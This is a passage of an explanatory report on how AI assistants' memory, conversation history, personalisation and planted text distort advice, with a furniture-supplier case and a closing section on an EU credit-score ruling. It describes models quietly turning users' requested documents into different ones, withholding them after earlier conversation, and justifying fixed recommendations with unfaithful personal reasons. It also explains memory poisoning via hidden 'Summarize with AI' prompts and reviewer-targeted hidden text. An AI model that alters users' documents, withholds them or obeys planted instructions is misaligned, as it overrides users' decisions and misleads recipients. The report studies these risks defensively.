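| Median of 18 models | 53% failed | 97.8% failed | 16.5% failed |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

The worst mixing of subjects occurred when memories of the user's education affected answers to medical questions. To check that the memories were responsible, the researchers shuffled them between cases, and the failure rates for unrelated facts fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the memories also reduced sycophancy substantially.

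The researchers built the cases with a search procedure that favoured those most likely to make models fail, so these figures do not show how often memory spoils an ordinary answer. In the first two groups, they also counted a case as failed if any of three responses failed. If a model fails 53% of cases under that rule, between 22% and 53% of its individual responses fail, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same cases. A rate of 97.8% corresponds to between 72% and 98%, which is still very high. The benchmark tests conversational assistants, not agents that plan or use tools, so it gives little evidence about whether the errors would grow or shrink over a task like comparing suppliers.

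### When history overrides the instruction

A long history can also make a model resist what its user now wants. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. The executive either stood by the decision, wavered over it or came to regret it. Then the executive changed course without giving a reason and asked for a document that carried out the new decision, such as an offer to reinstate Alex.

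Across 270 runs, the models supplied the document 197 times. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. When Yang made the same requests without the conversation history to every model except Gemini, the five models supplied all 130 documents. So the conversation, not the request itself, caused the resistance.

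Resistance is sometimes reasonable. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider, as an adviser might well do after hearing someone reverse a considered decision without explanation. Yang objects that the model held back the document until it got an answer. When the executive later invited the models' opinions, 268 of the 270 replies gave a view based on the earlier conversation. These included all 45 from GPT-5.5, which had never withheld anything, so a model can evidently keep such a view and still do as the user asks.

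Changes inside the document are harder to notice than a refusal. Yang found unrequested changes in 71 of the 197 documents, mostly apologies or conciliatory wording. That figure is hard to interpret because the comparison without a history covered only whether models supplied the document, not its wording. Even without a history, a model might apologize in any letter asking a dismissed employee to come back.

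A second scenario produced clearer cases. After a long discussion of taking a company public, its founder decided to keep it private and asked the model for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

Yang then tested what people do with a letter like that, in an experiment with 360 participants and a scripted assistant. Participants first worked with the assistant on a letter recommending a start-up to investors. When a major backer pulled out, they chose to withdraw their own investment and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without marking the change, and 45 of them sent it.

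Some of the 45 had noticed the difference. Afterwards, 34 said they now wanted a suspension, as did 43% of the people whose assistant had simply written the cancellation. The other 11 said they wanted to cancel, although they had just sent a letter that did something else. On average, the group with the altered letter did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than the group with the correct letter did. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter (47% to 60%, depending on how it objected, compared with 88%), but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

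Participants could read the letter and request changes but could not edit it themselves, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The history also came from one continuous scenario, and Yang describes the extension to memory across sessions as plausible but untested. There is still a risk to recipients, because an investor who received the letter could not compare it with the request, as the sender could.

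### Personal details as a means of persuasion

Knowing about a person can make an argument more persuasive to them without making it any better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers used real data, removed the companies' names, and chose companies that could reasonably be ranked in several ways. Participants then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

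The assistant argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and presented it as its own judgment. For half of the participants, it also tied its arguments to personal details such as their age, job, income, household and values. The researchers separately varied whether it matched its tone to the participant's personality. The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in every condition.

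With personal details, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without. They also ended up closer to the assistant's ranking. Matching the tone had no reliable effect.

The personal details made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the assistant: the quality of its answers, whether its ranking was right, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, and willingness to use it again. The data ruled out all but fairly small differences for every rating except likeability, which was slightly but not significantly lower with personal details. As in the bookshop, users' ratings of the assistant did not reveal the steering. Participants did feel more influenced with personal details (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 without), but this did not stop them from moving.

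The personal details changed how participants ranked the companies, but there is no sign that they would have changed where people invested. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted towards the assistant's favourite by almost the same amount with and without the details. There was no correct ranking, so participants who changed their minds had not made a mistake.

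Age and income are good reasons for choosing one investment over another, but they could not have influenced these recommendations, because the researchers fixed the ranking before the assistant received any information about the participant. When the assistant told someone that a company suited their stage of life, it was justifying a ranking already fixed, and it would have connected the same fact to any of the six possible rankings. Such an explanation is unfaithful even if every fact in it is true, and the person receiving it has little chance of telling it from advice based on their circumstances.

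### What personalisation is good for

Memory also makes advice better, often for the same reason that it makes it worse. A stored note that the factory needs a safety certificate could save the colleague from choosing a supplier that lacks one. Claude Opus 4.5 made full use of the relevant memories in 98 of the 100 *PersistBench* cases that called for them. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

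The programmer had asked for that rule to stay in force, but nobody in Yang's experiments had made such a request. Whether the user authorised the memory to govern later requests may therefore be a better test than whether the assistant complied. The test is hard to apply to something like the March entry, which is only a remark, because the colleague never said whether it should count in later decisions.

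Filtering memories does not easily separate good uses from bad ones. *PersistBench* tested giving models only the memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from unrelated facts fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another model choose the memories cut failures from unrelated facts to 31% and raised missed helpful memories only from 19% to 27%, but it hardly affected sycophancy. A remembered belief about supplier A is relevant to a question about supplier A, so the model still has to judge how much the belief is worth.

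Personalisation may also change what people tell the system. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek advice from a model every day for five days. Those with a personalised model differed from those without one in how they sought advice and shared information. If that holds over months, a memory system would affect what users later give it to store, which a single-session experiment cannot capture.

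### Planted memories

Text that the user didn't write can also end up in an assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were placing hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Visitors think they are only requesting a summary, but the assistant may treat the instruction as theirs too.

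Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. They describe all the companies, including a security vendor, as legitimate businesses. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial services, where bad advice can do serious damage. Companies could copy the practice without much technical skill because free tools, marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, already generated such buttons.

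These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or whether anyone bought something as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It did demonstrate the technique with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's list of memories. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor after clicking such a button is hypothetical.

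In laboratory tests, Pulipaka, Hlebik and their colleagues planted instructions in documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user and act on it in a later session. GPT-5.5 stored such memories in up to 99.8% of trials and Kimi K2.6 in 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 trials that aimed at actions such as using a tool. When the researchers combined all three steps of the attack in systems with a separate memory manager, the false memory produced the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of evaluations of ordinary conversation.

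The researchers used an automated search to find wording that worked, so a line of marketing copy behind a button would probably work less well. The paper also defines another of its headline figures, 60–89%, in two different ways. Its summary gives this as the share of retrieved false memories that led to the intended action, but its introduction gives it as the share of false memories that were retrieved at all. Even so, the low count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that a model doesn't have to follow every instruction in a document to store a memory.

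Microsoft says it now filters known attacks in its Copilot assistant, separates the user's instructions from outside content and watches for new patterns. It also published search queries that help companies find suspicious links in their email and chat. Separating instructions from content is harder in this case than for an ordinary web page, because the planted text arrives in the box where the user normally types. In the *Hidden in Memory* tests, some defences reduced the number of false memories, but they worked unevenly across models and attackers could adapt to them.

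### Text written for the model to read

A document can influence an answer without entering memory. Companies now pay specialists to make their products appear in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these specialists generate many versions of a text to match the questions people might ask, so that a search retrieves at least one. They also add wording meant to move the product up the model's list, and spread the result over blogs, reviews and sites such as Reddit that AI systems often cite.

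A user can see the ranking of search results and the labels on paid entries. In a written answer, promotional text may be one of the reasons for the recommendation, with nothing to show that somebody paid for it. Users also can't see how the system retrieved and ranked its sources. A customer or a marketing firm could have written the praise for Supplier A in an old trade review, and the agent's summary would probably read the same either way.

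How well this works is uncertain. Wen and colleagues note that most academic tests put the promotional text straight into the model's context, skipping the difficult step of getting a live system to retrieve it. Specialist firms measure their results on live systems but disclose little about their methods. Not all such promotion is harmful. A supplier that publishes its prices clearly also makes itself easier for an agent to recommend, and supplier C dropped out of the hinge comparison because its prices were not clearly published.

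In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 manuscripts on a public preprint server in which the authors had hidden instructions telling AI systems to review the paper favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white text or tiny print, so a person reading the page would see nothing unusual, but a model that received the file's text would get them too.

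Planted text in a manuscript puts the journal editor at risk, because the editor relies on the reviewer's report. If the reviewer gives the manuscript to a chatbot and submits the result as their own work, the editor receives a judgment swayed by text that neither of them has seen, and may not know that a model was involved. One author defended planting such text to Nikkei as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. But an instruction to praise the paper is a poor check, because it rewards the author and does nothing to expose the reviewer.

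Nikkei counted manuscripts but did not establish that any had received a better review. Rui Ye and colleagues had already shown in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) that invisible text could make a model inflate a paper's rating. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews pushed 12% of papers out of the top 30%.

Large machine-learning conferences responded with rules for both authors and reviewers. ICML declared in July 2025 that hiding a prompt in a paper to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden reviewers to write their reviews with language models. ICLR's rules for 2026 allowed it to reject papers containing such prompts and held reviewers responsible for whatever they submitted.

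In March 2026, ICML's organisers announced that they had used the same technique to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did. They hid instructions in the submitted papers telling any model that read them to include certain phrases in its review. They identified 506 such reviewers and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. This is good evidence that hidden text can affect what real reviews say, but weaker evidence that hidden instructions to praise a paper change verdicts. Adding a stock phrase is a much smaller change than recommending a bad paper, and a reviewer who edits the model's draft might notice the praise.

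An editor can check a manuscript for hidden text without the reviewer's help, because the editor has the file. Software can extract all the text in the file and compare it with what appears on the page. This only works when the recipient holds the document, so it doesn't help against a memory in someone else's account.

### What the user can check, and the recipient cannot

Microsoft's Copilot has a settings page that lists saved memories, where users can delete single entries or turn memory off. According to Microsoft, most assistants let users view what they have stored. A user who finds an unfamiliar company on the list can remove it. But a planted note that a company is reliable looks much like something the user might have said, and few people can confidently recall what they told an assistant months earlier.

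The list shows the store M, but not which entries R selected for a particular answer or how much each one affected it. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain any recommendation that looks suspicious. The explanation may reveal a planted entry, but it may also leave it out, as the hint tests showed.

A user learns more by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off. One of Yang's public reports describes an engineering student who did something similar. An assistant refused to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project while the student was logged in, but gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session. The difference in a single comparison like that could be due to chance, and Yang leaves the cause open.

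Deletion also has limits. It affects future answers but does not correct answers the user has already forwarded. It also does not remove influence within a long conversation, such as the one about Alex, where there is no stored entry to delete and the user has to start a new one.

The manager in the hinge case can do none of this. The memories belong to the colleague's account, and the forwarded sentence does not indicate that the agent used any. Asking the manager's own agent the same question would not test the colleague's entries, because that agent has a different memory, with other remarks and perhaps other planted notes. If the two agents disagreed, the manager would not know which memory had skewed the advice.

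The colleague could send the manager the whole list, but it might include notes about health, family or finances that the colleague has every right to keep private. One of those notes could even be what changed the agent's answer, since the *PersistBench* results suggest that facts from one part of a person's life can affect answers about another. The list may also have changed since the agent gave its answer. It would be more practical for the colleague to repeat the comparison several times with memory off and tell the manager whether the agent still chose supplier A. That would show the manager whether the colleague's memories had mattered without revealing them.

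## What people do with explanations, and with a view of the agent's choices

Few colleagues will rerun a comparison with the agent's memory turned off, so most managers will have only the recommendation and its stated reasons. Those reasons would still be useful if they led people to accept good advice more readily than bad. To test this, researchers have to measure how often people accept right and wrong advice separately, because an overall score can hide a loss on one of them.

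In an invented example, 80 of an agent's 100 recommendations are good. Without explanations, the manager accepts 68 of the 80 good ones and 10 of the 20 bad ones. With explanations, the manager accepts 74 good ones and 13 bad ones. Correct decisions rise from 78 to 81, but the factory makes three more bad purchases along with six more good ones. If a bad contract loses more than twice what a good one gains, the factory is worse off with explanations.

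### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Early studies often concluded that explanations help, because people who saw an AI system's answers and explanations decided more accurately than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people classifying hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it did nothing to help them notice its mistakes.

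Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn just by following an AI that was right 84% of the time.

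People did better when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. Adding an explanation of the answer made no significant difference (88%). On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw the explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

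The book reviews were an exception. On those, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. Participants had a chance to learn this because they found out after every question whether they had answered correctly. The furniture manager gets no such feedback on the suppliers the factory turns down.

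In one version of the explanations, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, and the display also gave arguments for the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was low. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but they were not significantly more accurate. Showing arguments for both answers made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But people who doubt an answer still have to work out the right one, and the explanations may not have helped with that.

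The AI in these experiments was a small text classifier that did not write its own explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) covers the explanations that language models write with their answers. The researchers first listened to people thinking aloud as they used a model's answers, then ran a controlled experiment that varied the features that had seemed to matter. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce reliance on incorrect answers.

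Sources and inconsistencies can help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. If the hinge agent had linked to supplier B's current price list, the manager could have found that the price in the comparison was out of date. But the manager would not have learned about the partner programme from a link to supplier A's product page. Some errors also produce no inconsistency, such as using last year's price throughout.

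Some explanations are deliberately misleading. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had people judge news headlines with help from an AI that sometimes gave false verdicts. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and a false verdict misled people more with an explanation than without one. Deceptive explanations had less effect when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict.

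The manager can check whether a stated reason supports the recommendation. For example, "Supplier A holds the certificate" is no reason to prefer A if supplier B holds it too. But this check doesn't catch factual errors. "Choose A, because it is cheaper than B" is logically sound, and only someone who knew that the price lookup had failed would question it.

### Influence that people underestimate

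People could protect themselves better if they knew how much a piece of advice had influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people in the United States, who rated four Amazon products as if buying them for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each of the three steps, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

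On average, a summary moved people's ratings about 0.6 points in its own direction, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. According to the published estimates, a summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and when a summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews.

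Participants also ranked how helpful each source had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although by Wang and colleagues' count it had influenced their ratings more than the reviews had in 27–28%. The researchers conclude that people relied on the summaries without recognising it. However, this analysis was exploratory, and someone could know that the summary had influenced them more and still find the reviews more helpful.

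The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It gives almost the same percentages for cases in which the summary had more influence than the reviews and for cases in which the summary had more influence but participants ranked the reviews higher. If both are right, participants almost never ranked the summary higher when it had influenced them more, but the paper also reports a modest tendency for rankings to follow influence. The evidence that people underestimated the summaries' influence is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they underestimated it.

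In the hinge case, the manager sees the agent's conclusion first and gets nothing else to check it against. A colleague who forwards a table of prices and dates could put it above the recommendation, so that the manager forms a view before reading the agent's. Wang and colleagues tested summaries of shoppers' opinions rather than purchasing advice, so their findings may not apply here, but changing the order would take no extra work.

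### Agreement with an advisor's reasons

People may also trust an advisor because its reasons match their own priorities. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values. The researchers used each participant's answers to infer which option in each dilemma their values favoured. Three AI advisors then replied, and participants chose which one they would want to consult about a similar decision.

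| Advisor | Recommended the option the person's values favoured | Argued from the person's own values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Same decision, other reasons | Yes | No | 29% |
| Same reasons, other decision | No | Yes | 40% |

The most popular advisor shared a person's values but reached the opposite conclusion. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children. People may like advice that takes their concerns seriously and still challenges them. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have picked this advisor because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

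The way the researchers prepared the replies also shows why shared reasons are a weak basis for trust. For each dilemma, a language model argued for each option from each of the two values. Human readers who did not know the intended labels identified the recommendation and the value at least 85% of the time. If a model can argue clearly from someone's priorities to either conclusion, an argument from those priorities is little evidence that the conclusion serves them. The investment assistant in Rahman and colleagues' experiment used people's personal details to defend a ranking fixed in advance, so its arguments were also little evidence that the ranking suited them. A manager who cares about reliability may like an agent that writes about reliability, but the agent could do so in support of any supplier.

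Park and colleagues then asked which advisor, if any, people would use for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. The earlier preference faded, and no advisor was a clear favourite. Across the same six tasks, people rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about which one to consult, but in 38% of choices about which one to let act on its own.

People distinguish between taking advice and handing over a decision, but in practice the difference can be small. A manager who signs based on one forwarded sentence has kept the final say but has not checked much. The study recorded which advisors people chose, not whether they followed the advice, and its dilemmas had no right answers, so it cannot show whether shared reasons lead people into mistakes.

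### Routes the agent did not take

An agent could also show people the results that other choices would have produced. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website, buys the tickets, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. The agent answered the question as asked, but the teacher also needed to know that the price depended on where the children lived. Even a completely honest account of how the agent found the price might not have prevented the mistake.

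Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that an agent should finish its task without interrupting the user, then display an "Agentic Path Map" of the main alternatives and where each would have led. They tested the idea on data analysis with 48 people who had some knowledge of statistics. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. For each question, the researchers used nine defensible analyses based on choices by human experts, and the results ranged from negative to positive.

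Participants recorded their belief about the answer, looked at results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and then recorded their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, with its reasons and code. This was always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other question they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid showing which choices had led to which result. The researchers calculated how much weight people gave to an extreme result as

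(final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 has given that result a weight of 0.7. When several results were shown, the researchers used the one the person had moved towards.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
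| Distance of final belief from the middle result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the range people thought plausible, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Effort caused by the difficulty of the material, on a nine-point scale | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Effort caused by the presentation, on the same scale | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
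| Useful effort put into understanding, on the same scale | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

People who saw the alternatives shifted their beliefs less towards an extreme result. They were not much less certain, even though the analyses they saw disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The display also took over two minutes longer to review and was harder to understand.

People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative model or control variable. Telling a manager to "check the agent's assumptions" may therefore do little good, because the manager would first have to think to ask what supplier C charges. It remains unclear whether a display should include three alternatives or nine, because the differences between the two versions were small and could have been due to chance.

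The experiment probably shows the benefit of seeing alternatives at its largest, because the agent reported an extreme result. An agent that chose a middling analysis would mislead people less, so alternatives would help less. Relying on the extreme result was not strictly overreliance, because each analysis was defensible and there was no correct answer. Human experts selected the alternatives, and an agent might select worse ones. Seeing several options can also help people find support for what they already think. One participant reported choosing the analysis that best reflected their own beliefs.

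For the hinge contract, a path map might include supplier B at its current price, supplier C after a request for a quote, and delivery a week later. If supplier A won only when delivery by the 30th was essential, the manager could ask the production planner whether that date mattered. Because each result would come from running the comparison, the manager would not have to rely on the agent's account of how it weighed price against delivery.

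But the map would contain only the alternatives someone had thought to include. The March entry would show up only if one alternative was running the comparison without memory. If every run included the instruction to prefer partners, supplier A might win them all, and the manager could mistake a shared bias for a robust result.

The extra time also limits where such a display makes sense. A buyer who reviewed 40 recommendations a week would spend another hour and a half on them, at 138 extra seconds each. That much extra time is reasonable for checking a three-year contract but too long for ordering screws. The agent also has to do more work to produce the alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure that work, and they note that it needs more study for purchases and other tasks that are hard to undo.

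### Choices listed while the agent works

People can see a path map only after the agent has finished. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested showing people an agent's unprompted choices while it was still working. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched their agent to catch mistakes, but they mostly found the running record of its steps unreadable. One interviewee, who could not judge what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it." Longer records may not help. Pu and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues showing that wordy reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they are doing.

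Their alternative, Sidecar, is a panel beside the conversation with the agent. A second model reads the user's request, the agent's visible reasoning, and the code or video the agent is producing. It lists "decisions worth reviewing", which are choices the agent made that the request did not specify. In the researchers' example, an agent building an app for a shared meal chooses a formula for how many dishes the guests will need, and the user can open that entry to see the formula in the code. The panel also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but nothing reaches the main agent unless the user sends it.

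Sixteen employees of a large technology company completed two tasks each, one with the panel and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. With the panel, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and they felt more involved in what the AI was doing. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered choices they did not want. One realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong kind of game, and intervened. In the task without the panel, the same person did not understand what the agent was making until the interface appeared.

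The drawback was greater mental effort, which participants rated at a median of 5 out of 7 with the panel and 2.5 without it. They opened only 45 of the panel's 112 suggestions. One designer wanted to know why the agent had chosen a font, but saw details of an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent. Another participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead.

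Pu and colleagues did not test whether people accepted the agent's good choices and rejected its bad ones, or whether the finished work was better. The panel combined several functions, so the gains may have come from chatting during the wait rather than from the list of decisions. Five of the sixteen participants said novelty contributed to their engagement.

A second model writes the list by interpreting the agent's work. When an entry includes a line of code, the user can confirm that the agent made that choice. An entry based only on the agent's reasoning text is no more reliable than that text, and the hint tests showed that such text can leave out what mattered. In the hinge case, the colleague might have learned from a panel that the agent had dropped supplier C because C published no prices, in time to request a quote. The panel would probably have omitted the March entry if the agent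 had never written about it. The manager would see none of this unless the colleague passed it on.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not always take more of their time. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for following several agents at once, and in a controlled study people using it identified key elements of an agent's record 38% faster. Participants in the path map study had a harder job, because they had to decide what to believe when the results conflicted. A good layout can help the colleague find the failed price lookup quickly, but the colleague still has to decide whether it matters.

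### The case for relying on a track record

Since explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, perhaps people should ignore them and rely on how well the system has performed in tests. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it did. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London thought that demanding an explanation could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system over a more accurate one that nobody can interpret.

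*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, recommends thorough testing as a more direct way than explanations to establish that a system is safe and reliable. This includes testing at hospitals other than those that supplied the training data. A common explanation method produces a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis. The map may highlight the right area of the lung, but it doesn't show what the system found there, and doctors may assume it was what they would have looked for themselves.

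The experiments on reliance support this view. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the confidence score was a kind of track record, because the researchers had adjusted it using reviews with known answers so that, ideally, about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% would be correct. People who saw only this score did as well as people who also saw an explanation.

But a track record has to be long enough to be informative. Suppose the hinge agent has made 30 good recommendations in a row. An agent that is wrong one time in ten would still do this about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so 30 successes make that error rate unlikely but do not rule it out. If each contract lasts three years, a factory may need decades to collect 30 results.

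### When the record carries over

Even a long track record may come from conditions unlike those behind the advice the manager is considering. An agent's answer depends on its context, which changes from one user to the next. The same model can give sound advice in a test with an empty memory and worse advice in an account with a misleading note in memory. In the bookshop experiment, the same five models steered far more people towards sponsored books when they were instructed to persuade.

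An overall success rate can hide this. Suppose 90% of an agent's recommendations are right, and 5% of all its recommendations involve a supplier in the partner programme. If it is right in only 40% of those cases, it needs to be right in just 92.6% of the others to keep its average at 90% (0.95 × 0.926 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.90). The published figure would be accurate, but the manager, who cannot see the system prompt, would not know that the hinge contract belonged to the 5%.

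This objection is much weaker when the record comes from the agent's real work. If an auditor randomly samples the recommendations the agent gave customers and checks which were right, the sample will include the customers' memories, the operator's instructions and the failed lookups in roughly their usual proportions. The manager can then use the average accuracy without knowing what was in any of those contexts, provided that nothing suggests this case is unusual and the operator has not changed the model or its instructions since. A separate accuracy rate for recommendations that favour partners would be even more useful, but the auditor would need to know which suppliers belong to the partner programme.

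It also fails when the context cannot vary much. A system that reads X-rays with fixed software and no memory is closer to a drug than to the hinge agent, as long as the patients and scanners resemble those in the tests. An operator could make its agent more like this system by switching off memory and using the same instructions and price database for every comparison. But the agent would then lose any useful facts it had stored, such as the factory's need for a safety certificate.

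Testing can also show that a particular kind of context has little effect. In Nakayashiki's experiment, misleading notes from earlier failures swayed some models but never led Claude Opus 5.5 to choose the worse tool. This is a reason to worry less about such notes with Opus 5.5, but not to worry less about partner instructions or planted web pages, which the experiment did not test.

The context that makes a past record misleading also affects the agent's explanation, and the manager cannot see it in either, so the objection does not favour explanations. Testing this particular recommendation would help, for example by rerunning the agent without the partner instruction or with supplier B's current price. For a single large contract, the manager could learn more from a few reruns than from either the agent's reasons or its average success with other customers.

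## The Austrian credit score: what a person is entitled to be told

European data-protection law protects the person a decision is about, and does not oblige anyone to rerun an agent's comparison for a buyer of hinges. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A dispute over a phone contract in Austria led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to decide what that phrase requires.

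### A contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the CJEU ruled on the case of a customer it calls CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had disclosed a score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The city considered that Dun & Bradstreet had explained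 enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK then went to a Vienna court, which put questions to the CJEU in 2022.

The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the information CK had received was wrong. That information, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had led the phone company to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, simply says that her score was good. The CJEU was more careful, because the result Dun & Bradstreet showed CK may not have been the one the phone company used. Either way, the explanation CK had did not account for the decision. If the Vienna court is right, her case resembles that of a model that adds numbers by one method and describes another.

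The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

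The CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company has to give this explanation even if its system is complex.

An invented example shows what a formula can leave out. Suppose an agency gives a person up to 100 points each for age, address and time at that address, and the score is the average. CK gets 70, 20 and 60, so her score is 50, and the phone company accepts only customers who score at least 55. The agency could truthfully tell CK that it weighted the three factors equally, but she would not learn from this that her address had received only 20 points, or that she needed a score of 55. It would be more useful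 to tell her that 35 points for her address would have raised her score to 55, enough for the company to accept her. She could then ask why her address scored so low, or point out that the agency had the wrong address.

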